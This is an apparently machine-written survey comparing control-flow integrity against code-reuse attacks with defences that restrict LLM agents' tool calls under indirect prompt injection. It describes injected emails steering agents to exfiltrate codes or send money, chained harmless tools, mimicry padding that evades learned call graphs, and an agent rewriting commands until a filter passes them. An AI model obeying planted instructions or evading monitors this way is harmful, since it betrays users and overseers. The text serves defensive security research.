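# Control-flow integrity for the tool calls of LLM agents

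## Code-reuse attacks, control-flow integrity and tool-using agents

A running program has the security property of control-flow integrity (CFI) if it follows only the paths in a graph fixed beforehand from trusted information. Researchers at Microsoft, Princeton and the University of California, Santa Cruz proposed CFI in 2005 to stop attackers from taking over a program by redirecting its execution through its own code. Versions of it are now in ordinary use. For example, Google has compiled Android's kernel with CFI since 2018.

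An LLM agent is a large language model that acts by calling tools, which are functions run by the software around it. These tools let it read mail, search files, book hotels or move money. An attacker can plant text in an email or a web page that may lead the model to use its ordinary tools in a sequence that serves the attacker. Several research groups have responded by restricting the agent's tool calls from outside the model, and some of them borrow the idea of control-flow integrity (CFI). Judging these designs takes some knowledge of both fields, so this section starts with CFI, the older of the two.

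### How an attacker reuses a program's code

When one function in a program calls another, the processor saves a return address, the place where execution should continue once the called function finishes, on the stack. This region of memory also holds the functions' local variables. Suppose a C program copies network input into a local array of 64 bytes without checking the input's length. Longer input overwrites the memory beyond the array, including the return address. When the function finishes, its return instruction loads the overwritten address, and the processor continues wherever the attacker chose.

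Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, divides such an exploit into two tasks: diverting the program from its normal course, and making it do something the attacker wants. In the classic attack, the input contained machine code for the second task, and the new return address pointed to that code. Defenders responded by making writable memory non-executable, a rule written W⊕X. An attacker could still write code into the program's memory, but the processor would no longer run it.

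This did not stop attackers from diverting the program. They pointed the return address at code the program already contained, usually the standard C library, libc, which nearly every Unix program loads. Defenders considered these "return-into-libc" attacks less dangerous than code injection because the attacker could only call one library function after another, without loops or branches, and the library's maintainers could remove the most dangerous functions. Shacham showed that attackers could get around both limits.

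The technique is return-oriented programming, which Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues define in *Return-Oriented Programming* as chaining short instruction sequences that are already in a program's memory and that each end in a return instruction. Each sequence is called a gadget. (Shacham used "gadget" for the attacker's stack entries together with the code they point to, but the narrower meaning is now common.) Gadgets are plentiful on Intel's x86 processors because instructions vary in length and nothing marks where one ends. If execution begins one byte late, the same bytes decode as different instructions, so a library contains many sequences that no compiler put there on purpose. Shacham's search tool went through about 1.2 million bytes of one version of libc in 1.6 seconds and found thousands of usable sequences.

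Three gadgets from that library are enough to write a value of the attacker's choice into memory. Say the program keeps a flag at address A that records whether the user has logged in, and the attacker wants to store the value V there. The overflow places these words on the stack, beginning where the return address used to be:

| Word on the stack | Effect |
|---|---|
| address of `pop %edx; ret` | the vulnerable function "returns" to this gadget |
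| A − 24 | the gadget moves this word into register edx, then returns to the next word |
| address of `pop %eax; ret` | the second gadget starts |
| V | the gadget moves this word into register eax, then returns |
| address of `movl %eax, 24(%edx); ret` | the third gadget writes V to the address in edx plus 24, which is A, then returns |
| address of the next gadget | the chain goes on |

The attacker subtracts 24 because the store instruction available in the library uses that offset, and the attacker can only use instructions that are already there. The attacker supplied only data, and every instruction that ran belonged to the program, so W⊕X does not prevent the attack. Shacham also built gadgets for arithmetic, conditional jumps and system calls, which together allow any computation. *Return-Oriented Programming on RISC-V* (Jaloyan, Markantonakis and colleagues, 2020) cites a remark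 by the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi that a program can be made to perform malicious computation even when malicious code is kept out of it.

### Checking each transfer against a graph

Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005) had built exploits from chains of existing code fragments before Shacham's paper, and in *Control-Flow Integrity* they proposed a defence against the whole class. Before the program runs, a tool computes its control-flow graph, in which the nodes are blocks of code and an edge from one block to another means that execution may pass from the first to the second. Execution must then stay on the graph while the program runs. The graph can come from analysis of the source code or the compiled program, from recorded executions, or from a handwritten policy.

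Most instructions that transfer control have a fixed destination, so a tool can check them once, in advance. Indirect transfers are harder to check because the program reads their destination from a register or from memory while it runs. CFI researchers call calls and jumps through pointers "forward edges", because they lead into new code, and returns "backward edges", because they lead back to a caller. To protect both, Abadi and colleagues rewrite the program to put an identifying number at every legitimate destination. Before each indirect transfer, the program compares the number at the destination with the one it expects, and stops if they differ.

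In their example, the function `sort2` calls a sorting routine, `sort`, twice, first with a pointer to the comparison function `lt` (less than) and then with one to `gt` (greater than). Both comparison functions begin with the number 17, and `sort` checks for 17 before it calls the pointer. If an attacker overwrites the pointer with the address of a library function that starts a command shell, the check fails because 17 is missing, and execution ends. The two places in `sort2` where `sort` may return are marked with the number 55, and `sort` checks for 55 before it returns.

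The scheme assumes a strong attacker who can change anything in the program's data memory at any moment. It works only if the attacker can never modify code or execute data, the identifying numbers never occur by chance elsewhere in the code, and the registers that the checks use are safe from tampering. Such conditions allowed Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005) to state the guarantee precisely in *A Theory of Secure Control-Flow*, though they acknowledged that "assumptions are often vulnerabilities".

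In tests, none of 18 buffer-overflow exploits from an existing test suite succeeded against protected programs. On standard benchmarks, the protected programs took 16% longer to run on average and 45% longer in the worst case. The group also reviewed well-known real exploits by hand and judged that CFI would have stopped all of them except Nimda and a few similar ones, which launched a dangerous program without leaving the control-flow graph.

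The graph gives more protection the more closely it fits the program. Abadi and colleagues used a rather loose graph, in which an indirect call could reach any function whose address the program used as a value anywhere. They argued that even a very coarse graph is worth having, because giving all function starts one number and all return sites another already prevents jumps into the middle of a function, which several of the exploits they studied needed. An attacker who can work with whole functions has more of them to choose from under a coarse graph than under a fine one.

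Protecting returns alone is not enough either, so a defence has to cover both forward and backward edges. In *Return-Oriented Programming without Returns*, Checkoway, Davi and colleagues built complete gadget sets for x86 and ARM processors from sequences that behave like a return but contain no return instruction.

### Why returns need a shadow stack

Backward edges raise a separate problem, because a function can return to the wrong call site and still pass the check. In `sort2`, the graph has an edge from the end of `sort` to the point after each of its two calls, since `sort` returns to both in a normal run. But an attacker who controls data memory can change the return address during the first call so that `sort` returns to the point after the second. The number there is 55, so the check passes and the program continues with its second array unsorted. If the second call had been a permission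 check, the attacker would have skipped it.

A better analysis of the program does not solve this problem, because the correct return address depends on which call is in progress, and a fixed graph does not record that. Making a separate copy of the function for each place that calls it leaves each copy with only one place to return to. Doing this for the whole program means copying every function into all its callers, which fails for recursive functions because nobody knows in advance how deep the calls will go.

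A shadow stack supplies the missing record. Each call writes its return address twice, once on the ordinary stack and once on a second stack that the attacker cannot write to. At each return, the usual implementation compares the two copies and halts the program if they differ. In Abadi and colleagues' version, returns used only the protected copy, so they needed no number check. Combined with CFI on the remaining transfers, this increased running time by 21% on average. Intel has since designed processor support for the version that compares the two copies.

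The shadow stack makes CFI exact for returns, and CFI protects the shadow stack by keeping the attacker from jumping to an instruction that could overwrite it. An error handler may abandon several unfinished calls, after which the top entries of the two stacks no longer match. The common fix is to discard shadow entries until they match again. Each thread needs its own shadow stack.

Abadi and colleagues saw that such a protected record permits stricter rules than "return to your caller". A policy could allow function *g* to call function *h* only if *f* had called *g* immediately before. With a full protected history of the run, it could require that *f* run no more often than *g*. They thought such rules might stop some "confused deputy" attacks, in which a program with legitimate authority is tricked into using that authority for someone else. They did not take the idea far because plain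 CFI already handled most of the attacks they cared about. For agents, the confused deputy is the main case, and rules over the history of a run matter much more.

### The agent loop and indirect prompt injection

An agent consists of a model, a set of tools and a harness. The harness is an ordinary program that sends the model a text, called the context, containing the user's request and a description of each tool. The model generates either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with certain arguments. The harness runs the function, appends the result to the context and sends the whole text back to the model, which generates the next call or the answer. This loop may run once or many times.

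An LLM agent receives the user's instructions and the contents of a stranger's email as text in the same context, and language models have no formal means of separating instructions from data. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by writing instructions where the model will read them. The injection is direct if the instructions come in the user's turn and indirect if they come in material that the agent fetches while working, such as a web page, a file or a tool result. The victim of an indirect injection is the user, who may only have asked for a summary.

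A user asks an assistant how many appointments they have today, which should take one call to read the calendar. But an attacker has sent an invitation whose description contains instructions to find a security code in the inbox and email it to a given address. If the model complies, the harness searches the inbox and then sends the email. Both tools are legitimate, and the user may need either of them tomorrow. The attacker changed which tools ran, and in what order, by adding only text, much as Shacham's attacker added only stack words.

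*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt injection with buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting, which all arise where control and data share a channel. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by fixing the structure of the query before filling in the user's input, so that the database can't interpret the input as a command. This works because the query language has a grammar, and natural language has nothing comparable.

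*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) lists incidents in which researchers got a web-browsing agent to download and run malware, and others in which they extracted private messages from Slack, a workplace chat service. *Bad Memory* (2026) reports that OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, ranked the hijacking of an agent's goals first in its December 2025 list of risks for agentic applications.

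Training the model to ignore planted instructions helps, but how much depends on the attacker. Peng and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign, the best earlier method of this sort, on an instruction-following benchmark. Fixed attack templates succeeded in 28.9% of cases, while an attacker model trained against the defence, with ten tries at each case, succeeded in 94.0%. Their own training method reduced the second figure to 9.0%. Attackers generally do better with more attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded, in coding tasks, where attack success rose from 4.7% at one attempt to 63.0% at a hundred. These results support putting a second barrier outside the model.

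### The reference monitor

Security engineers have called that kind of barrier a reference monitor since the 1970s. It checks every attempted action against a policy and blocks whatever the policy forbids. Narisetty and colleagues take its three requirements from the computer scientist Anderson: it must be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough to verify.

Applied to an agent, the first requirement means that every tool call must pass through the monitor before it takes effect. The harness is the natural place for the monitor, because the model only generates text and cannot run anything itself. This arrangement is weaker if one of the tools is a command shell, since a single approved call can set off many actions that never pass through the monitor. The monitor is tamper-proof if nothing the model reads can change the policy or the monitor's record of what has happened so far. The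 requirement that the monitor be small enough to verify favors a short deterministic program over a second language model acting as judge. Such a judge is itself open to injection, and Narisetty and colleagues observe that even a deterministic monitor is harder to vouch for when a language model writes its policy.

Checks on an agent's tool calls are easier to protect from the attacker than checks on a conventional program. Abadi and colleagues put their checks inside the program under attack, so much of their design goes into stopping the attacker from jumping around them. A monitor in the harness runs in separate software from the model, and hostile text reaches it only as tool calls and their arguments.

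A reference monitor enforces whatever policy it is given, which might be just a list of forbidden tools. CFI corresponds to a policy in the form of a graph of permitted calls, which determines which tool call may follow which history of calls. For a compiled program, static analysis can derive the graph from the code. An agent has no such code to analyse, so the graph has to come from somewhere else.

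### AgentDojo

Much of the evidence about such policies comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates environments in which an agent carries out office chores while some of the data it reads contains injected text. Its four suites contain 97 user tasks in total. A user task is a plain-language request, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and can require up to 18 tool calls. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Each suite pairs each of its user tasks with each of its injection tasks.

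The first version had 629 pairs. The version that Peng and colleagues used has 949:

| Suite | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, cloud drive) | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| All | 97 | 35 | 949 |

All of the growth is in Workspace, which began with six attacker goals. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025), a modified copy of the benchmark, added Workspace goals that involve stealing data in bulk, and the original has since adopted them.

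Ordinary code scores each run by checking the agent's output and the state of the environment before and after, to determine whether the user's task and the attacker's task each succeeded. A language model is not used as the judge because a successful injection might hijack it along with the agent. The checks produce three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without side effects that serve the attacker. The targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

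Each task also comes with a reference sequence of tool calls that accomplishes it. Debenedetti and colleagues included these sequences so that attack text could be placed where the agent will read it. The sequences are also useful to anyone who restricts the order of calls, since a graph of permitted calls that excludes a user task's reference sequence may well make that task impossible.

The 949 pairs combine only 97 requests and 35 goals, and 59% of them are from Workspace, so a defence that happens to suit email and calendars will look good in the overall average. *Bad Memory* also points out that every attack takes place within a single task, so the benchmark cannot measure the effect of instructions that an agent saves to its memory in one session and acts on in another.

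## Mapping programs onto agents

Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to forward the Acme invoice to accounting. The assistant has three tools: `search_mail` finds messages, `forward_mail` forwards a message to an address, and `send_money` pays an account. The job takes a call to `search_mail` and then one to `forward_mail`. Accounting's address comes from the company directory, which outsiders cannot edit. But anyone can send the worker mail, and an attacker has sent a message that mentions Acme and asks for a payment.

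The search returns the attacker's message along with the real invoice. If the model follows the planted text, it may call `send_money`. It may instead make only the two expected calls but forward the invoice to an address the attacker supplied. Or it may forward a fake invoice to accounting, so that the tools and address are right but the document is wrong. *AgentSys* (2026), a paper on agent memory, uses "control-flow manipulation" for injected text that changes which tools run, and "data-flow manipulation" for injected text that corrupts the data behind their arguments. Only the payment is a control-flow manipulation, so it is the only one of these outcomes that restricting the sequence of calls can prevent.

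### How well the parts correspond

| In a program | In an agent | In the Acme example | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | Harness | the software that runs `search_mail` when the model requests it | Close |
| Gadget | Tool | `send_money` | Close, except that a tool is a whole function |
| Corrupted return address | Injected text | the attacker's message | Loose |
| Control-flow graph | Permitted graph | search, then forward, then stop | Loose, because there is no code to derive it from |

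**Processor and harness.** A processor executes whatever instruction comes next, and a basic harness runs any well-formed call the model requests. But *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) notes that the application decides whether to execute a requested call. The central idea of CFI, a check before each transfer, therefore applies directly to tool calls.

An operating-system kernel may be an even better match for the harness. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, treats the model as an untrusted component, like a process whose system calls the kernel must handle safely even if the process is hostile. On this view, a tool call is a request across a security boundary, unlike a jump, which stays inside one program. CFI assumes that the program's code is sound and that the attacker has corrupted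 only its data, but in an agent, the untrusted model chooses the next step.

Gadgets and tools both exist before the attack, and both can have a legitimate use. But many of Shacham's gadgets were fragments that no correct run would execute, whereas a tool always runs as a whole. In this respect, an attack on an agent looks more like return-into-libc, which also used whole functions.

Even a very coarse control-flow graph protects a program against jumps into the middle of a function. An agent's harness already has this protection built in, so CFI is less valuable for agents in this respect. Any further protection has to come from restricting which tools run, in what order and with what arguments.

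**Corrupted return address and injected text.** Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that prompt injection resembles memory corruption because "LLM inputs are also LLM commands". Narisetty and colleagues also argue that the two are similar. The comparison fairly describes how the attack begins, but the resemblance does not go much further.

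A shadow stack works because a return address is a single value in a known place. No single place in the model's context holds the next tool call, and the same injected text may redirect one run but not another. A defender can check the resulting call but not what the attacker corrupted. Williams-King and colleagues point out that memory-safe languages such as Rust avoid the whole class of memory errors, but the assistant has no comparable error to remove because its job requires it to read the worker's mail.

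An agent is sometimes supposed to take new instructions from what it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this to a browser loading extra scripts while a page is open. The browser can usually identify where each script came from, and it can run the script with reduced permissions. Agents have no reliable version of either safeguard.

Injected text can also persist after the run that introduced it, whereas an overwritten return address disappears when its process ends. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) reports that, in tests on three language models, text stored in an agent's memory changed the choice and order of tools in later, harmless tasks. Separating the memory by role reduced these attacks but did not eliminate them.

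**Control-flow graph and permitted graph.** A conservative analysis of a program produces a control-flow graph that includes every transfer a correct run can make, so enforcing the graph does not interrupt correct runs. The same analysis of an agent's harness would produce a graph that permits every sequence of tool calls, because the harness loop can call any tool after any other.

A useful graph for an agent depends on the request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares agents with Android apps, which perform a fixed set of tasks and whose developers can declare the necessary permissions in advance. An agent gets its task in ordinary language, and the task can change along the way. For the Acme request, the right graph permits `search_mail`, then `forward_mail`, and no further calls. If the worker asks the assistant tomorrow to pay the invoice, that graph is wrong. Whoever draws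 up the graph may also leave out a call that turns out to be necessary, and enforcing the graph then stops the agent from completing a legitimate task.

### A definition of control-flow integrity for agents

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) adapts the definition of CFI to agents by treating an agent's control flow as the selection and sequence of its tool calls. A *control-flow plan* is a program, fixed in advance, that deterministically specifies this selection and sequence as a function of tool results and intermediate computations. An agent satisfies CFI if its execution stays within a control-flow plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

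*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) uses a matching definition, in which every action the agent executes must belong to a plan authorised beforehand and derived from the user's trusted request. The two papers share an author, so their agreement is not fully independent.

A plan for the Acme request might look like this:

```
messages = search_mail("Acme invoice")
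if exactly one message has an invoice attached:
    forward_mail(that message, accounting)
else:
    ask the user which message to forward
```

The attacker can influence which branch runs. For example, a second message with an invoice attached sends the assistant to the `else` branch. But no message can make the assistant pay anyone, because no line of the plan calls `send_money`.

The general reason is a matter of what depends on what. Write *u* for the trusted information and *r₁, …, rₖ* for the tool results so far. In an ordinary agent, the model *M* generates the next call from everything at once:

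next call = *M*(*u*, *r₁*, …, *rₖ*)

The attacker wrote some of the results, and a suitable result might lead the model to any call at all. With CFI, a planner *P* first produces a plan π from the trusted information alone, and the plan then determines the calls:

π = *P*(*u*), and next call = π(*r₁*, …, *rₖ*)

The attacker still controls some of the inputs to π, so they can influence which of its branches runs. But the results are not an input to *P*, so they cannot change π itself. The possible sequences of calls are those π can produce across all possible results, and this set is fixed before the assistant reads its first message.

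The definition does not limit how much a plan may permit. A plan that reads a tool's name from an email and then calls that tool would satisfy the definition but provide no protection. Abadi and colleagues faced the same issue with loose control-flow graphs. Saying that an agent "has CFI" is therefore informative only with a description of its plan.

Even a narrow plan can contain a dangerous branch. If the worker had asked the assistant to pay the invoice when it was under €500 and forward it otherwise, the plan would have to include `send_money`, and whoever wrote the invoice would control the condition. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a violation of CFI.

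Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark of such cases for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Attacks succeeded in 87.8% of 74 configurations against CaMeL-NOVA, a design that commits to a branching plan before it reads untrusted content, compared with 90.5% against an ordinary agent with no fixed plan. Fixing the plan therefore gives almost no protection where a dangerous branch exists. The benchmark doesn't measure how often real tasks contain such a branch, because its attacks were chosen to get past a plan. Zingrillo and colleagues conclude that agents also need data-flow integrity, which means that the outcome and the arguments of important actions stay within what the user authorised.

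The definition also covers multi-agent systems. Enforcing CFI in each agent does not ensure it for the whole system, because one agent's untrusted output can become another's instruction.

### Harmless calls that combine into harmful ones

The comparison with code reuse assumes that an attacker can do serious damage with legitimate tools alone. The largest test of tool chains built for this purpose is in *STAC* (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining) by Li, He and colleagues (2025). The attacker is the user, or someone with access to the user's account, rather than a stranger who plants text in an email. This attacker types requests directly to the agent and cannot alter the tools or their output.

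An automated system devises a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last reveals the harmful purpose. It runs the chain in the simulated environment to confirm that it works, then writes an innocent-looking request for each step. In one example, every step looks like routine file cleanup, but the last one destroys the only remaining copy of a document.

The benchmark contains 483 validated cases. Across eight models from 2024 and 2025, the attacks succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average, with up to three conversational turns for the final step. The success rate was above 90% for seven of the models and 77.8% for Magistral Small, partly because Magistral Small was sometimes unable to carry out the request.

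In these tests, the agents received the earlier steps of the chain as a ready-made conversation history and had to decide about only the last one. Li and colleagues also tried a single prompt for the final goal, without this history, on 390 of the cases. It succeeded 72.8% of the time, against 95.1% for the full method. So the chain made a real difference, but most of the attacks would probably have worked without it. GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged their success. On real file-system and browser tools, where the attacker knew only the tool descriptions, the success rate fell to 35.5%.

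A defensive prompt that told GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of each call helped only briefly. It reduced attack success on the first turn from 87.4% to 58.6%, but success was back at 86.7% by the third turn.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, extended the method and tried it on somewhat newer models, which their makers have since replaced. They also tested injections spread over several tool results, where the attacker controls the environment and the user is honest:

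| Model | Tool chaining (attacker is the user) | Task injection (attacker controls what the agent reads) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.3% | 0.0% |

The comparison is rough because the tasks in the two columns differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that success rates for malicious users don't carry over to prompt injection.

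The attacker's identity matters even more for CFI, because a plan derived from the user's request offers no protection against the user, who supplies the trusted input. An employer could still impose rules on every user, such as requiring confirmation before any deletion. Li and colleagues note that designs which separate trusted instructions from untrusted data do not target their attack. *STAC* is therefore good evidence that tools can serve as gadgets, but it provides no evidence about whether injected text can make an agent chain them.

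Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, come closer to the injection case and themselves draw the parallel with return-oriented programming. Their attacker acts through text planted in a code repository or through work orders written by an outsider, such as issue tickets. In their simplest example, one tool checks configuration files and saves a report, and another posts a report to a team's web address. The checker has no network access, and the notifier has no permission to read credentials, but the two can leak credentials outside the company when run in sequence. The tools never call each other. The agent sets the order, and a shared file passes data between them, much as registers carry values between gadgets.

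Of the benchmark's 360 attack tasks, 354 ran to completion. Attacks succeeded in 72.9% of those with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 79.4% with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 84.5% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Shah and Kathrotia attribute the rise to better planning and error recovery, which also help an agent complete a harmful chain of actions. On the 280 core tasks, the success rate with Gemini 3.5 Flash ranged from 5.7% for a complicated kind of data theft to 100% for weakening a system's encryption settings. The benchmark has only 30 prompt injection attacks, 19 of which succeeded with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

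Five scanners that inspect tools one at a time flagged none of the 32 tools in the benchmark. The tools are harmless by design, so flagging one would have been a false alarm. The result still shows that inspecting tools before installation cannot catch this kind of attack.

It is less clear that a permitted graph would catch it. Shah and Kathrotia also wrote 100 legitimate tasks that use the same 32 tools. One tool posts test-coverage figures to a chat channel in a legitimate task and sends out database credentials in an attack. If the calls come in the same order in both, a rule about order cannot distinguish them.

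The paper's own defence, CompGuard, therefore records where data came from, gives each tool permissions that expire when it finishes, and has the Linux kernel enforce the limits on files and network connections. It blocked every attack that reached a restricted action, although in two runs a small write got through before the shutdown. Agents completed 98 of the 100 legitimate tasks with CompGuard, compared with 91 without it, mainly because fewer runs timed out.

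A weaker version of the defence, which only filtered the text of tool calls, reduced average attack success on the core tasks from 79.6% to 66.9%. For attacks that injected shell commands, success rose from 57.1% to 63.3%, because the model responded to the filter's error messages by rewriting the command until it passed. The tool call is therefore too coarse a unit of control flow for an agent with a shell.

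### Different defences with similar names

Some work borrows the vocabulary of CFI but does not restrict sequences of tool calls. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, March 2026) is the easiest to confuse with work that does. It describes a gateway that screens a request before it reaches the model. The gateway divides the prompt into segments and ranks them by authority: system instructions first, then the developer's, the user's, and finally retrieved documents. It searches the lower-ranking segments for suspicious phrases and for text that imitates a higher-ranking role. Depending on what it finds, it passes the request on, removes the imitation or blocks the request.

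On a custom set of 150 samples, the gateway intercepted all 100 attacks and none of the 50 harmless requests, with a median delay of 0.04 milliseconds. Alam and colleagues caution that the set is small and not very diverse. The rules match patterns in the text, so an attacker who words the instruction differently may get past them. In the Acme example, the gateway might catch a crude injection in the retrieved message. If it missed one, it could not stop the model from acting on it, because it does not check the model's tool calls. The paper presents CFI as an inspiration rather than a direct theoretical transfer, which seems right.

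*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) is closer to control-flow integrity because it describes a system that checks tool calls before they run. The system checks whether trusted information authorises the call itself, each of its security-relevant fields and its exact effect. For example, a file path taken from an error log may fill in the path field of a call, but the log is not allowed to determine which tool runs. The system does not require a graph of the whole task, although its check on the call itself can take into account the order and number of earlier actions.

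Santos-Grueiro's rule is also stricter than CFI about branches. The definition of Peters-Gill and colleagues allows an untrusted email to decide whether a planned call takes place, while Santos-Grueiro's rule allows this only if trusted code has first checked the relevant value and released it for that purpose. In 400 test runs with a coding agent, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised call, and the agent completed 231 of the tasks safely.

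*Knowledge Return Oriented Prompting (KROP)* (2024) describes an attack named after return-oriented programming. The attacker combines "gadgets", which are references to things the model saw in training, so that a forbidden instruction never appears literally in the prompt. This gets around prompt filters but involves no chain of tools.

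## Learning the permitted graph from recorded runs

An agent's harness contains no code from which to derive a useful graph, but its operator can record the agent's tool calls during legitimate use. The most direct approach is to note which call follows which in these records and block any call that does not fit. Intrusion detection researchers tried this on ordinary programs in the 1990s. Others later showed that attackers could evade it with a mimicry attack, which also matters for agents.

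### Monitoring system calls

A Unix program affects the rest of the machine through system calls, which are requests to the kernel to open a file, start a process or send data. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, proposed detecting attacks by looking for unusual short sequences of these calls. They slid a window along the trace of a normal run and stored which calls followed which at each distance. Take this normal run and a window of four calls:

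open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

The database then allows `open` to be followed by `read` or `getrlimit` one place later, `mmap` two places later, and `mmap` or `close` three places later. If a new run has `open` in place of the second `mmap`, 4 of its 18 pairs are missing from the database, a mismatch rate of 22%.

Forrest and colleagues mainly tested sendmail, a mail server, with 112 messages written to exercise as many normal variations as they could. These produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 database entries with a window of six, and hardly any new entries appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Successful attacks on sendmail had mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2%. Normal runs had no mismatches, partly because the researchers added every mismatch from a normal message to the database. They expected false alarms wherever the recorded runs missed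 a legitimate variation.

Forrest and colleagues attributed sendmail's regularity to its code, which is fixed and makes system calls at fixed places. Agents lack this constraint but are still fairly regular. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built finite automata (graphs of states and permitted transitions) from twelve public collections of agent runs. The automata had only 7 to 43 states but replayed nearly all the steps in runs held back from training. On a customer-service benchmark, one automaton built from the runs of four models replayed all four models' runs perfectly, so the tools and tasks seem to shape the sequences more than the model does. The automata were meant to predict the next step and spot failing runs, not to block attacks.

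### Mimicry attacks

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, showed how to hide an attack inside a sequence that the monitor accepts. They assumed an attacker who has already taken over the program unnoticed, and who knows how the monitor works and roughly what its database contains. Let *A* be the set of sequences the monitor accepts and *M* the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. An undetected attack exists exactly when the two sets overlap:

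*A* ∩ *M* ≠ ∅

*M* is large because the attacker can pad the attack with "no-ops", calls whose effect is irrelevant to the goal. Opening a file that does not exist is one example: the call fails, but the monitor sees only that the program made it. Nearly every system call can serve as a no-op. If the attack needs the calls *m₁*, …, *mₙ*, and *N\** stands for any number of no-ops, then *M* contains every sequence of the form

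*N\** *m₁* *N\** *m₂* *N\** … *mₙ* *N\**

A finite automaton can describe each set, so a standard algorithm can compute their overlap. In Wagner and Soto's experiments, the computation took less than a second.

Wagner and Soto tried their search on pH, a descendant of Forrest's monitor, after training pH on two days of file downloads from an FTP server. The attack script they chose made 15 system calls, and the search found no way to hide it because three of the calls it needed never appeared in a reachable place in the database. They therefore changed the attack to add an administrator account to the password file instead of opening a command shell. The new version took eight calls, which their tool hid among more than 120 others without causing any mismatches. They checked this sequence against the database but did not build a working exploit from it.

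Attackers often did not need padding, because most monitors of the time ignored call arguments and treated opening a system library the same as opening the password file.

A more precise model leaves less room for mimicry. In 2001, Wagner and Dean derived such a model from a program's source code instead of from recorded runs. They warned that an imprecise model contains "impossible paths", which the monitor accepts although the program could never take them.

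An attacker can use any of an agent's read-only tools as padding. This attacker is weaker than Wagner and Soto's in one respect, because injected text has to persuade a model to make each call in a long sequence, while their attacker executes the sequence directly. Their test still applies, so someone who has learned a graph for an agent can write down the harmful sequences, allow harmless calls in between, and compute the overlap with the sequences the graph permits before using the graph.

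### How two harmless runs create a harmful path

Suppose the office assistant from the Acme example also handles salaries, and its operator has recorded two legitimate runs:

| Task | Recorded calls |
|---|---|
| Forward an invoice | `search_mail` → `find_contact` → `forward_mail` |
| Pay a salary | `open_payroll` → `find_contact` → `send_money` |

Under a pairwise rule, a call is permitted if it directly followed the previous call in at least one recorded run. The pair `search_mail` → `find_contact` is in the record, and so is `find_contact` → `send_money`. The rule therefore permits

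`search_mail` → `find_contact` → `send_money`

although no recorded run did this. An attacker who plants a message in the mailbox can now aim for a payment. The two runs share a node, and the graph forgets how the assistant got there.

Cho and colleagues build their automata this way, merging all states that share a last activity, and prove that the result may accept sequences nobody observed. This is useful for prediction because the automaton can follow new runs. In the collections they tested, their automata still rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled ones. An attacker's sequence is neither random nor shuffled, so these tests don't show how often the automata would reject an attack.

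Defining each state as the current tool and the one before it removes the unwanted path, because only `forward_mail` can then follow `search_mail` and `find_contact`. But the worker may one day ask the assistant to pay the invoice that Acme mailed. That request takes the same three calls as the attack, so the monitor blocks it. If the operator adds this run to the record, the monitor stops blocking the request but also permits the attacker's path again.

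Padding can also defeat a longer memory. Suppose both tasks sometimes look up two contacts in a row. After two lookups, a memory of two calls contains only `find_contact`, `find_contact`, so the graph again permits both `forward_mail` and `send_money`. The attacker needs to add only one lookup, which is a no-op in Wagner and Soto's sense. Any fixed-length window has this weakness if the recorded runs can fill it with the same calls.

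### AgentGuardian

*AGENTGUARDIAN* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to agents and combines the graph with learned limits on arguments. The system starts with a staging phase, in which users give the agent valid tasks while a monitoring tool logs its calls. *AGENTGUARDIAN* assumes nothing misleading happens during this phase. The operator can drop rare inputs automatically or have IT staff review them.

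The system builds a graph from the logs, with an edge from one tool to another if the second directly followed the first in at least one recorded run. As written, this is the pairwise rule and has the shared-node problem. But the paper's sample policy is stricter, because it lists the whole sequences of earlier calls that may lead up to each tool and marks which tools may repeat.

To limit arguments, the system converts each recorded call into a list of 150 numbers that represents its input, its result, the model's stated reasoning and figures such as the time of day. It then groups similar calls and turns each group into a rule, which is a range for numbers and a regular expression (a pattern that describes a set of strings) for text. The system drafts the regular expression from shared beginnings and endings, and a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) consolidates it. One resulting policy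 lets a research agent read only text files in two folders, and only between 07:33 and 20:25. In one folder, the file's name must also begin with "ai" and end with "-2025".

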